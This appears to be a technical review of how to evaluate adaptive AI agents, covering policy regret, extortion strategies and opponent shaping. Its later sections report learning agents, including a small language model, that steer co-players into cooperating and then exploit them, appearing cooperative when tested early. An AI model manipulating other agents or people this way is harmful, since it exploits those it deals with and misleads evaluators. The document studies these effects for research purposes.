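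The evaluator also chooses how deeply the co-players model the newcomer. In ConventionPlay, level-0 agents follow one convention regardless of their partner, level-1 agents adapt to level-0 agents, and the level-2 agent under test tries to lead those that can adapt. The levels could continue forever, since each agent can model the other's model of itself. Trivedi and colleagues point out that any practical test must stop at some level, so the evaluator should state which.

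More levels don't necessarily produce a better agent. With adaptive partners, the five-level method in the table scored only slightly higher than a two-level version's 24.0. ConventionPlay did better because its training included partners with different limits. The co-players' depth also matters, because two agents that each wait for the other to lead can get stuck, as happened to several methods in a simulated manufacturing task.

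The evaluator also has to say which outcome the test should measure. A score taken while the co-players are still changing reflects a temporary situation, but their adaptation may lead to any of several equilibria, or to none. Mammadli and colleagues note that strong policies eventually become indistinguishable in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because every equilibrium has the same payoff. In other games, the evaluator should report how often the group reached each equilibrium, which also helps estimate equilibrium selection risk.

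In some games, theory gives a single equilibrium against which an evaluator can compare adapting agents. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used a sealed-bid auction with four bidders, in which the highest bidder pays its own bid. In the standard equilibrium, each bidder offers 75 percent of what the item is worth to it. Language-model agents started with a rule to bid 90 percent and could revise their written strategies, and the paper measured how far their bids were from the equilibrium as everyone adapted. If a group never settles, the evaluator can instead average the payoffs over a period long enough to cover the fluctuations.

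### Comparing runs

When co-players adapt, two policies being compared soon face different opponents. A higher score may then reflect a better policy, weaker opponents or luck. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem within their system, where an agent's revised strategy could look worse merely because its rivals had improved at the same time.

In an auction experiment, researchers saved copies of the opponents' strategies as the agents evolved. They tested each proposed revision by playing it and the current strategy against the same saved opponents, with the same random draws for variables such as the item's value. The agent adopted the revision only if its estimated gain passed a threshold. The saved opponents came from several recent generations, because a revision that beats only the latest ones may be exploiting a temporary weakness. Bids stayed closer to the equilibrium than under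 a method that revised strategies from feedback without such a check.

Using the same random draws also makes the comparison more precise. If A and B are the payoffs of the two strategies in one game, then:

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose each payoff has a standard deviation of 10. With separate random draws, the variance of the difference between two payoffs is 100 + 100 = 200. If shared draws give the payoffs a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 200 − 2(0.8)(10)(10) = 40, so the evaluator needs only a fifth as many games for the same precision.

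These comparisons are static because the saved opponents can't respond to the revision. To compare two policies dynamically, an evaluator could start a run with each policy from the same saved population, with the same learning rules and random draws, and let the co-players adapt. The two groups of co-players would start to behave differently, but over many runs the average difference between them would come from the policies under test.

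The highest possible score varies from partner to partner. In an earlier version of their paper, Sriraman and colleagues divide an agent's score by the highest score any policy could reach with the same partner. An agent that scores 36 when the highest possible score is 40 gets 90 percent, while one that scores 60 out of a possible 100 gets 60 percent. The highest possible score is easy to find for a partner with a few known conventions, but much harder for one that keeps learning.

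*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) makes a similar adjustment for partners that change strategy partway through a task, when no single response is best throughout. It uses *tracking regret*, which compares an agent with the best sequence of choices that changes only a limited number of times. Policy regret also accounts for how the partner would have reacted to those other choices, which neither tracking regret nor the post-switch shortfall does.

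### Objections to dynamic evaluation

One objection is that simulated agents may not adapt as real people and companies would. Trivedi and colleagues accept that this is a problem for every method they consider, though it takes a different form in each:

| Method | Who or what adapts | What must resemble real use |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated populations | Software agents | How the agents respond to the newcomer |
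| Repeated sessions with people | Participants who return several times | The participants and the time between sessions |
| Adaptive attack tests | Adversaries that learn from each attempt | The attackers likely to appear |
| Prediction markets and similar systems | Participants who react to the system's outputs | The participants and their incentives |
| Reweighted records of past use | Nobody yet, since the method for adapting agents is still undeveloped | The conditions in the records |

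Trivedi and colleagues give Melting Pot as an example of a simulated population, but its background agents don't learn during a test, so it doesn't meet their definition of dynamic evaluation.

A static test assumes that nobody adapts, so it doesn't avoid the problem. A rough estimate of adaptation can be enough to choose between policies. In the prisoner's dilemma example, a defector that will be in use for 100 rounds earns more than a reciprocator only if the residents take more than 50 rounds to respond, so the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the delay is 10 rounds or 30. A small trial in real use could provide such an estimate, though rivals may ignore a trial and respond only to a full release.

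Another objection is that dynamic scores are not comparable, since each policy affects how the other agents in its test adapt. Mammadli and colleagues warn against comparing their results against fixed models with those against adaptive opponents, because the pools of opponents differ. Trivedi and colleagues agree that one score from one run would be only a demonstration. Fixed starting populations and repeated runs solve part of this problem. The remaining difference in opponents is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, because a policy that drives its partners away should score lower for doing so.

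The third objection is that a capable enough AI system could predict how everyone would respond and plan for it, so adaptation would just be a harder prediction problem. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a new system creates situations with no past data, that people respond to the predictions themselves, and that responses can combine in too many ways to model. They point to financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts. They also argue that people affected by a decision should be able to challenge it even if the predictions behind it are correct. This last argument is a reason to limit what such a system may do, but it doesn't show that the system would predict badly.

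Predictions can be accurate even when people's reactions to them change the outcomes. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a learner can always find accurate predictions efficiently in this setting, provided that it can observe the outcomes that follow. Here "accurate" means that the predictions match the outcomes on average, including within many subgroups.

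But Perdomo also proves that such predictions can have the worst possible performative risk. Suppose an event always happens if the forecast is above 50 percent, never happens if it is below, and happens half the time if it is exactly 50 percent. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is right on average but can't say anything useful about a particular case, while one who always says 100 percent is right every time.

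Accurate prediction is therefore not enough for good decisions. In the experiments by Shukla and colleagues, the method with the best predictions also had the largest shortfall. Even if a future system could predict the other agents' responses and plan well around them, a buyer would need evidence that it did. A static test can't provide that evidence, because its co-players don't respond to the system.

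## How can a score account for what the others would have done?

Evaluators often want to know a policy's regret, which is how much more another policy would have earned in its place. When co-players react, regret depends on whether the evaluator keeps their moves the same or lets them respond to the other policy.

### External regret

Online learning theory studies algorithms that make a series of decisions and learn from the results. Its standard measure is *external regret*:

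external regret = payoff of the best fixed action against the others' recorded moves − payoff actually earned

A fixed action here means the same move in every round. A learner has "no external regret" if its total external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

The measure makes sense when nothing reacts to the player, as in weather forecasting, but much less sense when the opponent adapts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that it compares the player with someone who makes different moves while the opponent keeps reacting to the original ones.

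The residents from the previous section start defecting permanently 20 rounds after a player first defects. Over 100 rounds against them with Axelrod's payoffs, a constant defector earns 180 points and a constant cooperator earns 300.

The residents cooperated with the defector in 20 rounds and defected in 80. Against those moves, constant cooperation would have earned only 60 points, so the defector has no external regret. The residents cooperated with the cooperator in all 100 rounds, and constant defection against those moves would have earned 500. The cooperator therefore has an external regret of 200, although it earned far more than the defector.

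A learner can reduce its external regret by making the alternatives look bad. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm for finding a move that always leads the opponent to make every option equally bad. If the algorithm keeps playing that move, its external regret stops growing, even though the algorithm is doing as badly as possible.

### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed a different comparison, which they named *policy regret*:

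policy regret = payoff the best alternative would have earned, with the others reacting to it − payoff actually earned

If the alternatives are again constant cooperation and constant defection, the two measures give opposite verdicts:

| Policy used for 100 rounds | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 180 | 0 | 120 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

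The figures depend on which alternatives the evaluator allows. A player who cooperates for 80 rounds and then defects for 20 earns 340 points, because the match ends before the residents respond. Including that policy among the alternatives raises both policy regrets by 40 points.

The regret used to rank policies in a payoff table falls between the two measures, because the other agents can react within a match but their policies stay fixed.

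### Tit-for-tat under both measures

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to alternatives that respond to the history of play and can change over time. They call the result *repeated policy regret*. Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0.

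Players who keep their external regret low end up defecting, because defection earns more than cooperation against any recorded move. Each then earns 0.2 per round. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each, but their external regret grows by 0.4 every round, because constant defection would have earned 1 per round against the other player's recorded cooperation.

Repeated policy regret takes the retaliation into account. A player that defects gains 0.4 in that round. If it then goes back to cooperating, it earns 0 in the next round instead of 0.6, and if it keeps defecting, it earns 0.2 in each later round. Only a defection in the last round goes unpunished, so the regret is 0.4 however long the game lasts. After 100 rounds, each tit-for-tat player has an external regret of 40 and a repeated policy regret of 0.4.

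Two players who defect unconditionally also have no repeated policy regret, because neither could have earned more against a co-player who always defects. Low regret therefore shows that a policy did about as well as its co-players allowed, but the outcome may still be bad for everyone. However, Liu and colleagues report that learners who minimise a simplified version of this regret can reach the better of two equilibria in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters earn 1 each by cooperating and 0.5 each by hunting alone.

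### When the two measures conflict

It might seem that a player with low policy regret must also have low external regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, disprove this with a game in which the payoff depends on the player's last three moves:

- If the previous two moves were the same, the player earns 1/2 for repeating them and 1 for switching.
- If the previous two moves differed, the player earns 0 whatever it does.

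The best plan is to make the same move every time, which earns 1/2 per round. This plan has no policy regret, but its external regret grows by 1/2 per round because a different move would have earned 1 in every round against the recorded history. A player who alternates between two moves earns nothing. This player has no external regret, since no other move would have helped in any round, but its policy regret grows by 1/2 per round. The paper proves that there are games where every sequence of moves with low regret on one measure has high regret on the other.

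The opponent in such a game has no interests of its own. The conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that have no external regret and are *stable*, meaning that a change in the other player's last few moves barely affects what the algorithm does next. Several standard algorithms are stable because they base each choice on results from the whole game. The opponent would then have made nearly the same moves even if the other player's last few moves had been different, so replaying the record is a good approximation.

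This result doesn't cover reactions that build up slowly over a long game, because its version of policy regret changes only the player's most recent moves before each round. It also excludes tit-for-tat, which fails the stability condition because a single move decides what it does next. Liu and colleagues object that this condition restricts how far opponents can adapt.

### Policy equilibrium

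A Nash equilibrium assumes that the others carry on as before when one player deviates. The 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues introduces the *policy equilibrium*, in which nobody gains by deviating once the others have reacted. It describes each player by a rule that maps the other player's recent moves to a next move, and allows the pair of rules to be random. The rules form a policy equilibrium if, for each player and every fixed action a:

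long-run payoff under the current rules ≥ long-run payoff from always playing a while the other player's rule responds

Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate meet this condition, and so do two constant defectors. With Axelrod's payoffs, the tit-for-tat players each earn 3 per round, while one who switched to constant defection would soon earn 1.

Arora and colleagues prove that players without policy regret end up in the set of policy equilibria. This set includes every coarse correlated equilibrium, the type of mediator's plan behind deviation ratings, and some other outcomes. One of these is mutual cooperation between tit-for-tat players, which is not a coarse correlated equilibrium because a player could gain by ignoring the mediator and defecting, earning 5 if the other kept cooperating. An evaluator who expects co-players to react therefore has to consider a wider range of outcomes.

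### Why no method works against every opponent

No learning method can guarantee low policy regret against all adaptive opponents, because one early move may have permanent consequences. In the 2012 proof by Arora and colleagues, the opponent picks a move X that the player might make in the first round. If the player makes that move, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, whereas any other first move means it never loses anything.

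If the player opens with X with probability p, its average loss and its policy regret are both about p per round. Its external regret is zero, because after the first round no move would have made a difference. When there are only two moves, the player must open with one of them at least half the time, so some opponent can always make it lose about 1/2 per round on average.

Opponents can have this effect without being malicious. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) describes a game in which a player earns 2 per round if its partner follows the same convention, 0 if the partner follows the other one, and 1 if the partner falls back on a safe option. Each of two possible partners expects a different convention and switches to the safe option for good if the player ever departs from it. A player who doesn't know which partner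 it has met can do no better than guess, which earns 1.5 per round on average instead of 2.

Loftin and Oliehoek prove that learning can fail even without permanent grudges, because a partner that would eventually adjust to any fixed action may take longer and longer to do so. Fictitious play, a standard learning rule that responds to the other player's average past behaviour, can slow down in this way. After 100 rounds of one convention, a partner using fictitious play needs to see more than 100 rounds of the other convention before it switches.

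An evaluator can still measure policy regret in these cases, but high regret may reflect an unlucky first move rather than a poor policy.

### Limited memory

Guarantees become possible when the effect of old moves wears off, as when the opponent reacts only to the player's last m moves. Arora and colleagues' method holds each choice for a block of more than m rounds, so only the first m rounds of a block reflect choices from earlier blocks. Longer blocks reduce the influence of those rounds but leave fewer blocks for comparing actions.

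With a suitable block length and a fixed list of actions, total policy regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(2/3). Average regret per round then falls as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that this is essentially the best possible rate when switching actions carries a penalty and players see only their own payoffs. If they also see the payoff every other action would have given, regret can grow as slowly as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

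Limiting the opponent's memory is not enough in games where a policy must specify a move for many situations. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves that a learner may have to try every policy if the opponent can respond to similar policies in completely different ways. With two moves, ten situations and two steps per game, there are more than a million (2^20) deterministic policies.

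They therefore add two conditions. The opponent must keep the same reaction rule throughout, and its response in any situation must depend only on what the learner's recent policies do in that situation. If the opponent reacts only to the current policy, the learner has only 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 responses to estimate, and its policy regret can grow as slowly as √T.

### Gradual forgetting and slow change

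Liu and colleagues prove that repeated policy regret can stay low only if the alternative policy changes slowly. An alternative that can change freely makes the comparison unfair because it is chosen in hindsight. In a coin-guessing game, it would guess every toss correctly, while any real player can be wrong half the time.

They also prove that neither the alternative nor the co-players can have perfect recall. Limiting memory to a few rounds doesn't ensure this if co-players remember both their own moves and the player's. An agent that always repeats its own last move needs to remember only one round, yet its reaction in the second round can last for the rest of the game.

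Liu and colleagues instead assume gradual forgetting. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, then for every move:

probability after one history ≥ (1 − γ^(L+1)) × probability after the other

Here γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and a lower value means faster forgetting. If γ is 0.5 and the last nine rounds agree, earlier rounds can change these probabilities by only about 0.1 percent.

Under gradual forgetting and a slowly changing alternative, they show that average regret can fall towards zero, provided that the learner can solve an optimisation problem that may be intractable. They also give two more practical methods, which differ in the co-players they allow:

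- The first limits only the regret from changing the policy in one round at a time. In two-player games, its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8. A co-player who cooperates half the time after one history could then cooperate at most 56 percent of the time after any other, which rules out anything like tit-for-tat.
- The second limits the full repeated policy regret. It requires co-players to have a fixed memory length, change their policies slowly and make every possible move with at least some minimum probability. A tit-for-tat player who makes the wrong move 10 percent of the time would qualify. However, halving the average regret can take 16 times as many rounds, even if the total amount of change in the policies stays the same.

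*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies games where the player sees only part of the situation. Policy regret can again grow as slowly as √T if co-players respond similarly to policies that look similar to them, and forget old policies either completely or gradually. The paper proves that no method can make regret grow more slowly with T.

Arora's method models the game and the co-players' reactions, then uses the policy that looks best under the most favourable model consistent with the data. After each change of policy, it discards the first few games while the co-players adjust. It drops a policy as soon as new results contradict the model used to choose it. Without this check, a bad policy could stay in use for a fixed fraction of the run. The method's guarantee covers the number of games needed, but the planning step can take an impractical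 amount of computation.

### Why records are not enough

An evaluator who has only a log of past play generally can't calculate policy regret. The constant defector's log shows that the residents cooperated for 20 rounds and then defected for 80, but not whether they were reacting to the defector. If they were, constant cooperation would have earned 300 points and the policy regret is 120. If they would have stopped cooperating after round 20 anyway, constant cooperation would have earned 60 and the policy regret is zero.

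More detailed logs don't necessarily help. Nguyen-Tang and Arora note that learners gain no general advantage even if the opponent reveals its full policy after each game, because the comparison depends on the policies the opponent would have used against someone else.

### Reruns with resettable co-players

The most direct solution is to rerun the test with the alternative policy and the same saved co-players, as in the dynamic comparisons of the previous section. This works when the evaluator controls the co-players and can restore everything that affects their behaviour, including their memory and anything they have learned. Evaluators can usually do this with scripted programs and saved copies of learning agents. They can also do it with a language-model agent if the same model version is still available and they can clear its notes. They can't do it with people or companies, because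 people and companies remember the first run.

Reruns can take many rounds of play. Testing ten alternatives in 50 matches each, with 100 rounds per match, takes 50,000 rounds. The highest of ten noisy averages is also likely to overestimate that alternative's true payoff. If all ten alternatives were equally good and each average had a standard error of 2 points, the highest would exceed the true value by about 3 points on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by picking the best alternative in one set of runs and measuring its payoff in another. Even then, the true policy regret may be higher, because an untested policy might have done better.

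### Trials without a reset

If the evaluator can't reset the co-players, it can try several policies on them in turn, using blocks as in the learning methods above. If the co-players need 20 rounds to forget the previous policy, a block of 50 leaves 30 usable rounds. Testing ten policies in five blocks each takes 2,500 rounds, of which the evaluator discards 1,000. Discarding these rounds also removes any short-term gains, such as the 100 points that the defector earned before the residents responded, so the trial measures only what a policy earns after the others have adjusted.

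Such trials work with partners that Loftin and Oliehoek call *flexible*, meaning that a trial of some fixed length gives a good estimate of a policy's long-run payoff, whatever happened before it. An evaluator can look for lingering effects of earlier play by testing the same policy after two very different predecessors. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the trials are too short or the partners don't forget.

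Partners that use fictitious play are not flexible, because they take longer to adjust as the history grows. Partners that hold permanent grudges are not flexible either, because the first bad policy would spoil every later trial. With inflexible partners, the evaluator needs a new group of co-players for each policy. The groups must be similar and must not learn from each other's experience.

### Modelling the reactions

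The evaluator can also build a model of how the co-players react and test alternative policies against it. This requires fewer live trials, but the data must include the co-players' responses to several policies. The evaluator could not tell from the defector's log alone whether the residents stopped cooperating because of the defector or would have stopped anyway.

The model also needs some assumption that links tested policies to untested ones, such as Arora's condition that co-players respond similarly to similar policies. It may fail if, for example, a rival ignores small price cuts but starts a price war after a large one. A short live trial of the recommended policy can reveal such an error, but it is much less likely to reveal that the model wrongly rejected a better policy, since the evaluator never tries that one.

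## What if the newcomer influences what the others learn?

Learning agents change their behaviour according to the payoffs they receive. A newcomer that affects those payoffs can therefore influence what its co-players learn, and it may score highly because they learn to behave in ways that benefit it. Researchers call this influence *opponent shaping*. It can lead a group out of mutual defection, but it can also leave the co-players worse off than before the newcomer arrived.

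### Extortion strategies

The simplest example is a fixed policy that remembers only the last round. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such a policy can set the ratio between the two players' gains in a long prisoner's dilemma, whatever the co-player does. A player's gain is its average payoff minus what it would earn under mutual defection, which is 1 with Axelrod's payoffs:

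extortioner's payoff − 1 = χ × (co-player's payoff − 1)

The extortioner chooses χ, the extortion ratio. For a ratio of 3, one suitable policy is:

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extortioner's gain − 3 × co-player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
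| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts the extortioner's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. The fourth column is always 26 times the third. A short proof in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, relies on this kind of proportionality. An agent's rate of cooperation cannot rise or fall forever, so the changes in the third column average zero over a long game. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means the extortioner gains three times as much as its co-player. The co-player's moves affect how often each row occurs but not this ratio.

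The co-player can therefore raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's even more, and it earns the most by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, and the average payoffs are:

Co-player: 3 × 7/11 = 1.91

Extortioner: 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73

Press and Dyson simulated co-players that learned by making small changes that raised their own payoff. Against an extortioner with a ratio of 5, every run ended with the extortioner earning its maximum of 3.94 and the co-player earning 1.59. A higher ratio gives the co-player less reason to cooperate, because its payoff for cooperating falls towards the 1 it could get by defecting.

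A co-player that accounts for the extortioner's choices may do better by refusing to cooperate. Refusal lowers both players' payoffs, but it lowers the extortioner's more, so the extortioner may reduce its demand. Press and Dyson compare this refusal to rejecting an unfair offer in the ultimatum game. But refusal doesn't help if the extortioner's policy is fixed.

### Extortioners as residents

An extortioner does well against a learner but badly against several other co-players. In the table, each pair shows the policy's own long-run payoff per round, then its co-player's:

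| Co-player | Extortioner (ratio 3) | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that ends up cooperating | 3.73, 1.91 | 3, 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Constant defector | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Extortioner | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Two extortioners earn 1 each because neither cooperates again once both have defected. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also earn 1 each, because tit-for-tat always ends up with the same average payoff as its co-player, and two players with equal payoffs can have gains in a ratio of 3 to 1 only if both gains are zero.

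Compared with tit-for-tat, the extortioner earns 0.73 more from each learner but 2 less from each tit-for-tat player. It earns more overall only if learners are at least 2.75 times as common as tit-for-tat players. An evaluator who tests it only with learners will therefore overrate it.

A population of extortioners also fails the invasion test. A constant cooperator among them earns 1.91, while they earn 1 from each other, so cooperators spread. But an extortioner among cooperators also earns more than they do, 3.73 to 3. If these are the only two policies, the population settles at 5/9 cooperators and 4/9 extortioners, and both policies average about 2.5.

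Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, prove that extortion with any finite ratio above 1 is not evolutionarily stable. They also examine a related policy that fixes its co-player's payoff at 2. Against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, this policy earns 2.45 while Pavlov earns 2. But Pavlov players earn 3 from each other, and they eliminated the other policy in every starting mix that Adami and Hintze tried.

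Such policies could survive by recognising and cooperating with their own kind. With this ability, the payoff-fixing policy in Adami and Hintze's example could displace constant defectors once it made up 20 percent of the population. They expect this advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to imitate the recognition signal or detect it themselves.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found in simulations that extortion, like spite, did well only in very small populations. In larger ones, extortioners sometimes helped cooperation begin. They could spread among constant defectors by neutral drift, and the Pavlov strategy could then replace them.

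### Relative speed of adaptation

Extortion is more likely to succeed when the two players come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because extortioners then never meet each other. But once their co-players always cooperate, extortioners are tempted to always defect, which would earn them 5 per round instead of 3.73. If they do, their co-players will learn to defect as well.

Slow adaptation protects the other agents from the newcomer's influence. Hilbe and colleagues simulated a host species and its symbionts, organisms that live inside it, playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When both evolved at similar speeds, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they earned more at first, but the hosts eventually began extorting them and took more than 90 percent of the gains from cooperation. Biologists call this advantage of slower evolution the *Red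 King effect*.

The slower side doesn't always win. *Learning, evolution and population dynamics* (Jost and Li, 2010) studies a market in which a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Any price can be an equilibrium. The population with simpler strategies usually had the advantage, because it tended to reach an equilibrium that favoured it more quickly, and the other side then had to accept it. The two results may be compatible, since in both models the winning side holds its position while the other side is still adjusting. The advantage would then go to the side that settles first on a favourable policy, which need not be the slower learner.

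Differences in learning speed can also change the outcome when no agent is trying to influence the others. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that all played each other and repeatedly adjusted their policies to raise their own payoffs. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, they all ended up defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population settled on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat and earned close to the maximum payoff.

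This is because cooperating benefits an agent only if enough others reciprocate. Suppose that cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its co-player's by b, and that the co-player's probability of cooperating is higher by r after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating once more then benefits the agent when b × r is greater than c, or equivalently when r is greater than c/b. In the simulations, this threshold was one half. Fast learners soon stopped reciprocating, but slow learners continued long enough for cooperation to become worthwhile for the others.

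### Extortion against people

People are less compliant than the learners in Press and Dyson's simulations. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, but weren't told what they were playing against. Half played against an extortioner. The other half played against a generous program, which gave them similar incentives to cooperate but let them earn at least as much as it did.

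The extortioners outscored their human opponents but earned only 0.19 to 0.21 euros per round, while the generous programs earned about 0.24. People cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extortioners and 68 percent against generous programs. Against the stronger of the two extortioners, a person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said equality had influenced their decisions.

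Other experiments found conditions in which extortion does pay:

- In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), participants knew that they were playing a computer and the games were long. Extortion then earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortioners finally averaged more than mutual cooperation would have paid.
- *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016) gave one player in each group the power to replace a co-player. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 used extortion. They earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for those who did not, while their co-players earned 16.1 instead of 22.1.
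- D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

An AI system that profits by extorting software co-players may therefore earn less from people, especially if they care about fairness and think that resistance could change its behaviour, so results with software are weak evidence about results with people, and vice versa.

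### LOLA and the extra gradient term

An extortioner's policy is worked out in advance, but an agent can also learn how to influence others. The best-known early method for this is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as if its co-player's policy were fixed, whereas a LOLA learner predicts the co-player's next learning step and accounts for how its own policy affects that step.

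The stag hunt shows the difference. Suppose that hunting stag pays 1.5 if both players do it and 0 for a player who does it alone, while hunting hare always pays 1. Let p and q be the two players' chances of hunting stag. The first player's expected payoff is:

1.5pq + (1 − p)

A small increase in p changes this at a rate of 1.5q − 1. If p and q both start at 0.5, the rate is −0.25, so an ordinary learner will hunt stag less often.

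A LOLA learner expects the other player to follow the same reasoning and change q by η(1.5p − 1), where η is the other player's learning rate. With η = 1, the first player's expected payoff after that step is:

1.5p(q + 1.5p − 1) + (1 − p)

Increasing p from 0.5 now raises the payoff at a rate of 0.5, because it also encourages the other player to hunt stag. The LOLA learner therefore hunts stag more often.

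Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, write out the general rule. If v1 and v2 are the players' expected payoffs and θ1 and θ2 are their policy settings, with one setting each, the first player follows:

∂v1/∂θ1 + η × [(∂²v1/∂θ1∂θ2)(∂v2/∂θ2) + (∂²v2/∂θ1∂θ2)(∂v1/∂θ2)]

An ordinary learner uses only the part before the bracket. The first product in the bracket measures how the first player's change affects the value of the other player's next step to the first player, and the second measures how that change affects the step itself. In the example, the three parts are −0.25, −0.375 and 1.125, which add up to 0.5.

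Bouteiller and colleagues simulated populations of 200,000 learners who met at random. In the stag hunt, ordinary learners ended up hunting hare, while LOLA learners ended up hunting stag. But in Hawk-Dove, a game like Chicken, two LOLA learners earned less than two ordinary learners. Each LOLA learner chose the aggressive move 70 percent of the time because it wrongly predicted that the other would back down.

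### Learning as part of the game

LOLA requires access to the co-player's policy settings and learning rule, and it predicts only a few steps ahead. Later methods such as M-FOS (2022) treat the co-player's whole learning process as one long game. The two agents play a series of ordinary games, and the co-player updates its policy after each one. The agent using the method, called the shaper, aims to maximise its total payoff over the series, so it may accept a low score in early games if this teaches the co-player to behave in ways that raise the shaper's later scores.

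*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) improved this approach for co-players that learn from many games at once. If a co-player updates its policy after a batch of 100 games, one move in one game has only a small effect on the update, but the update changes the co-player's behavior in all its later games. The paper's method gives each move credit for its effects across the whole batch. Agents trained without this correction failed to cooperate in the same experiments.

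The trained agents extorted ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma. They first steered their co-players towards cooperation and then exploited them near the end of the series. An evaluator who stopped early would have recorded them as cooperative. The section on adaptation describes the reverse case, in which retaliation is delayed and a short test makes a defector look better than it is.

Two such shapers can do much better against each other than two fixed extortioners, provided that they keep learning. When Meulemans and colleagues trained policies that had already learned to extort against each other, the policies began to cooperate, because each rewarded the other for cooperating more. Agents trained in a mixed group of shapers and ordinary learners also cooperated with each other. But groups of only shapers kept defecting against each other, because none of them could observe how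 an ordinary learner responds to incentives.

This also helps explain why LOLA's results depend on how many learning steps it predicts. Two LOLA agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma when they predicted a few steps, but when they predicted many, each tried to extort the other and both received low rewards.

A co-player can be shaped even when its policy is fixed. Weis and colleagues froze one of their networks, which could still adapt during a game, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the network by exploiting the way it adapted. A high score against a frozen co-player may therefore still come partly from shaping.

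### Shaping in language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping with two copies of a small language model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each copy was trained to earn a higher payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earned 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

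The agents played series of five games of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner saw only the previous round and updated its policy after every game. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its policy only at the end of the series. In this game, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's. The researchers chose the lower rate to keep training stable, but it made the shaper the slower side to adapt, as in the Red King effect.

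Two ordinary learners ended up earning 1 each per round. When a shaper was paired with an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 and the learner earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then only enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and then gradually stopped cooperating. By the end, it defected while its opponent cooperated in about 97 percent of rounds.

The shaper's extra information didn't explain the result. When the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a count of past outcomes in the current game, both still earned 1. They also varied how often the opponent cooperated at the start of training:

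| Opponent's initial chance of cooperating | Shaper's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 3.99 | 0.01 |
| About 50% | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| About 25% | 3.98 | 0.07 |

The shaper averaged 3.97 across the three. Opponents that were less cooperative at first kept slightly more, and the shaper had to cooperate with them for longer before it could exploit them. However, the researchers trained a new shaper for each opponent and adjusted its training settings, so the results don't show that one shaper could exploit a learner it had never trained against.

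Shaping also worked in Chicken, where the shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. Two ordinary learners averaged 2 each, since either might be the one who yielded.

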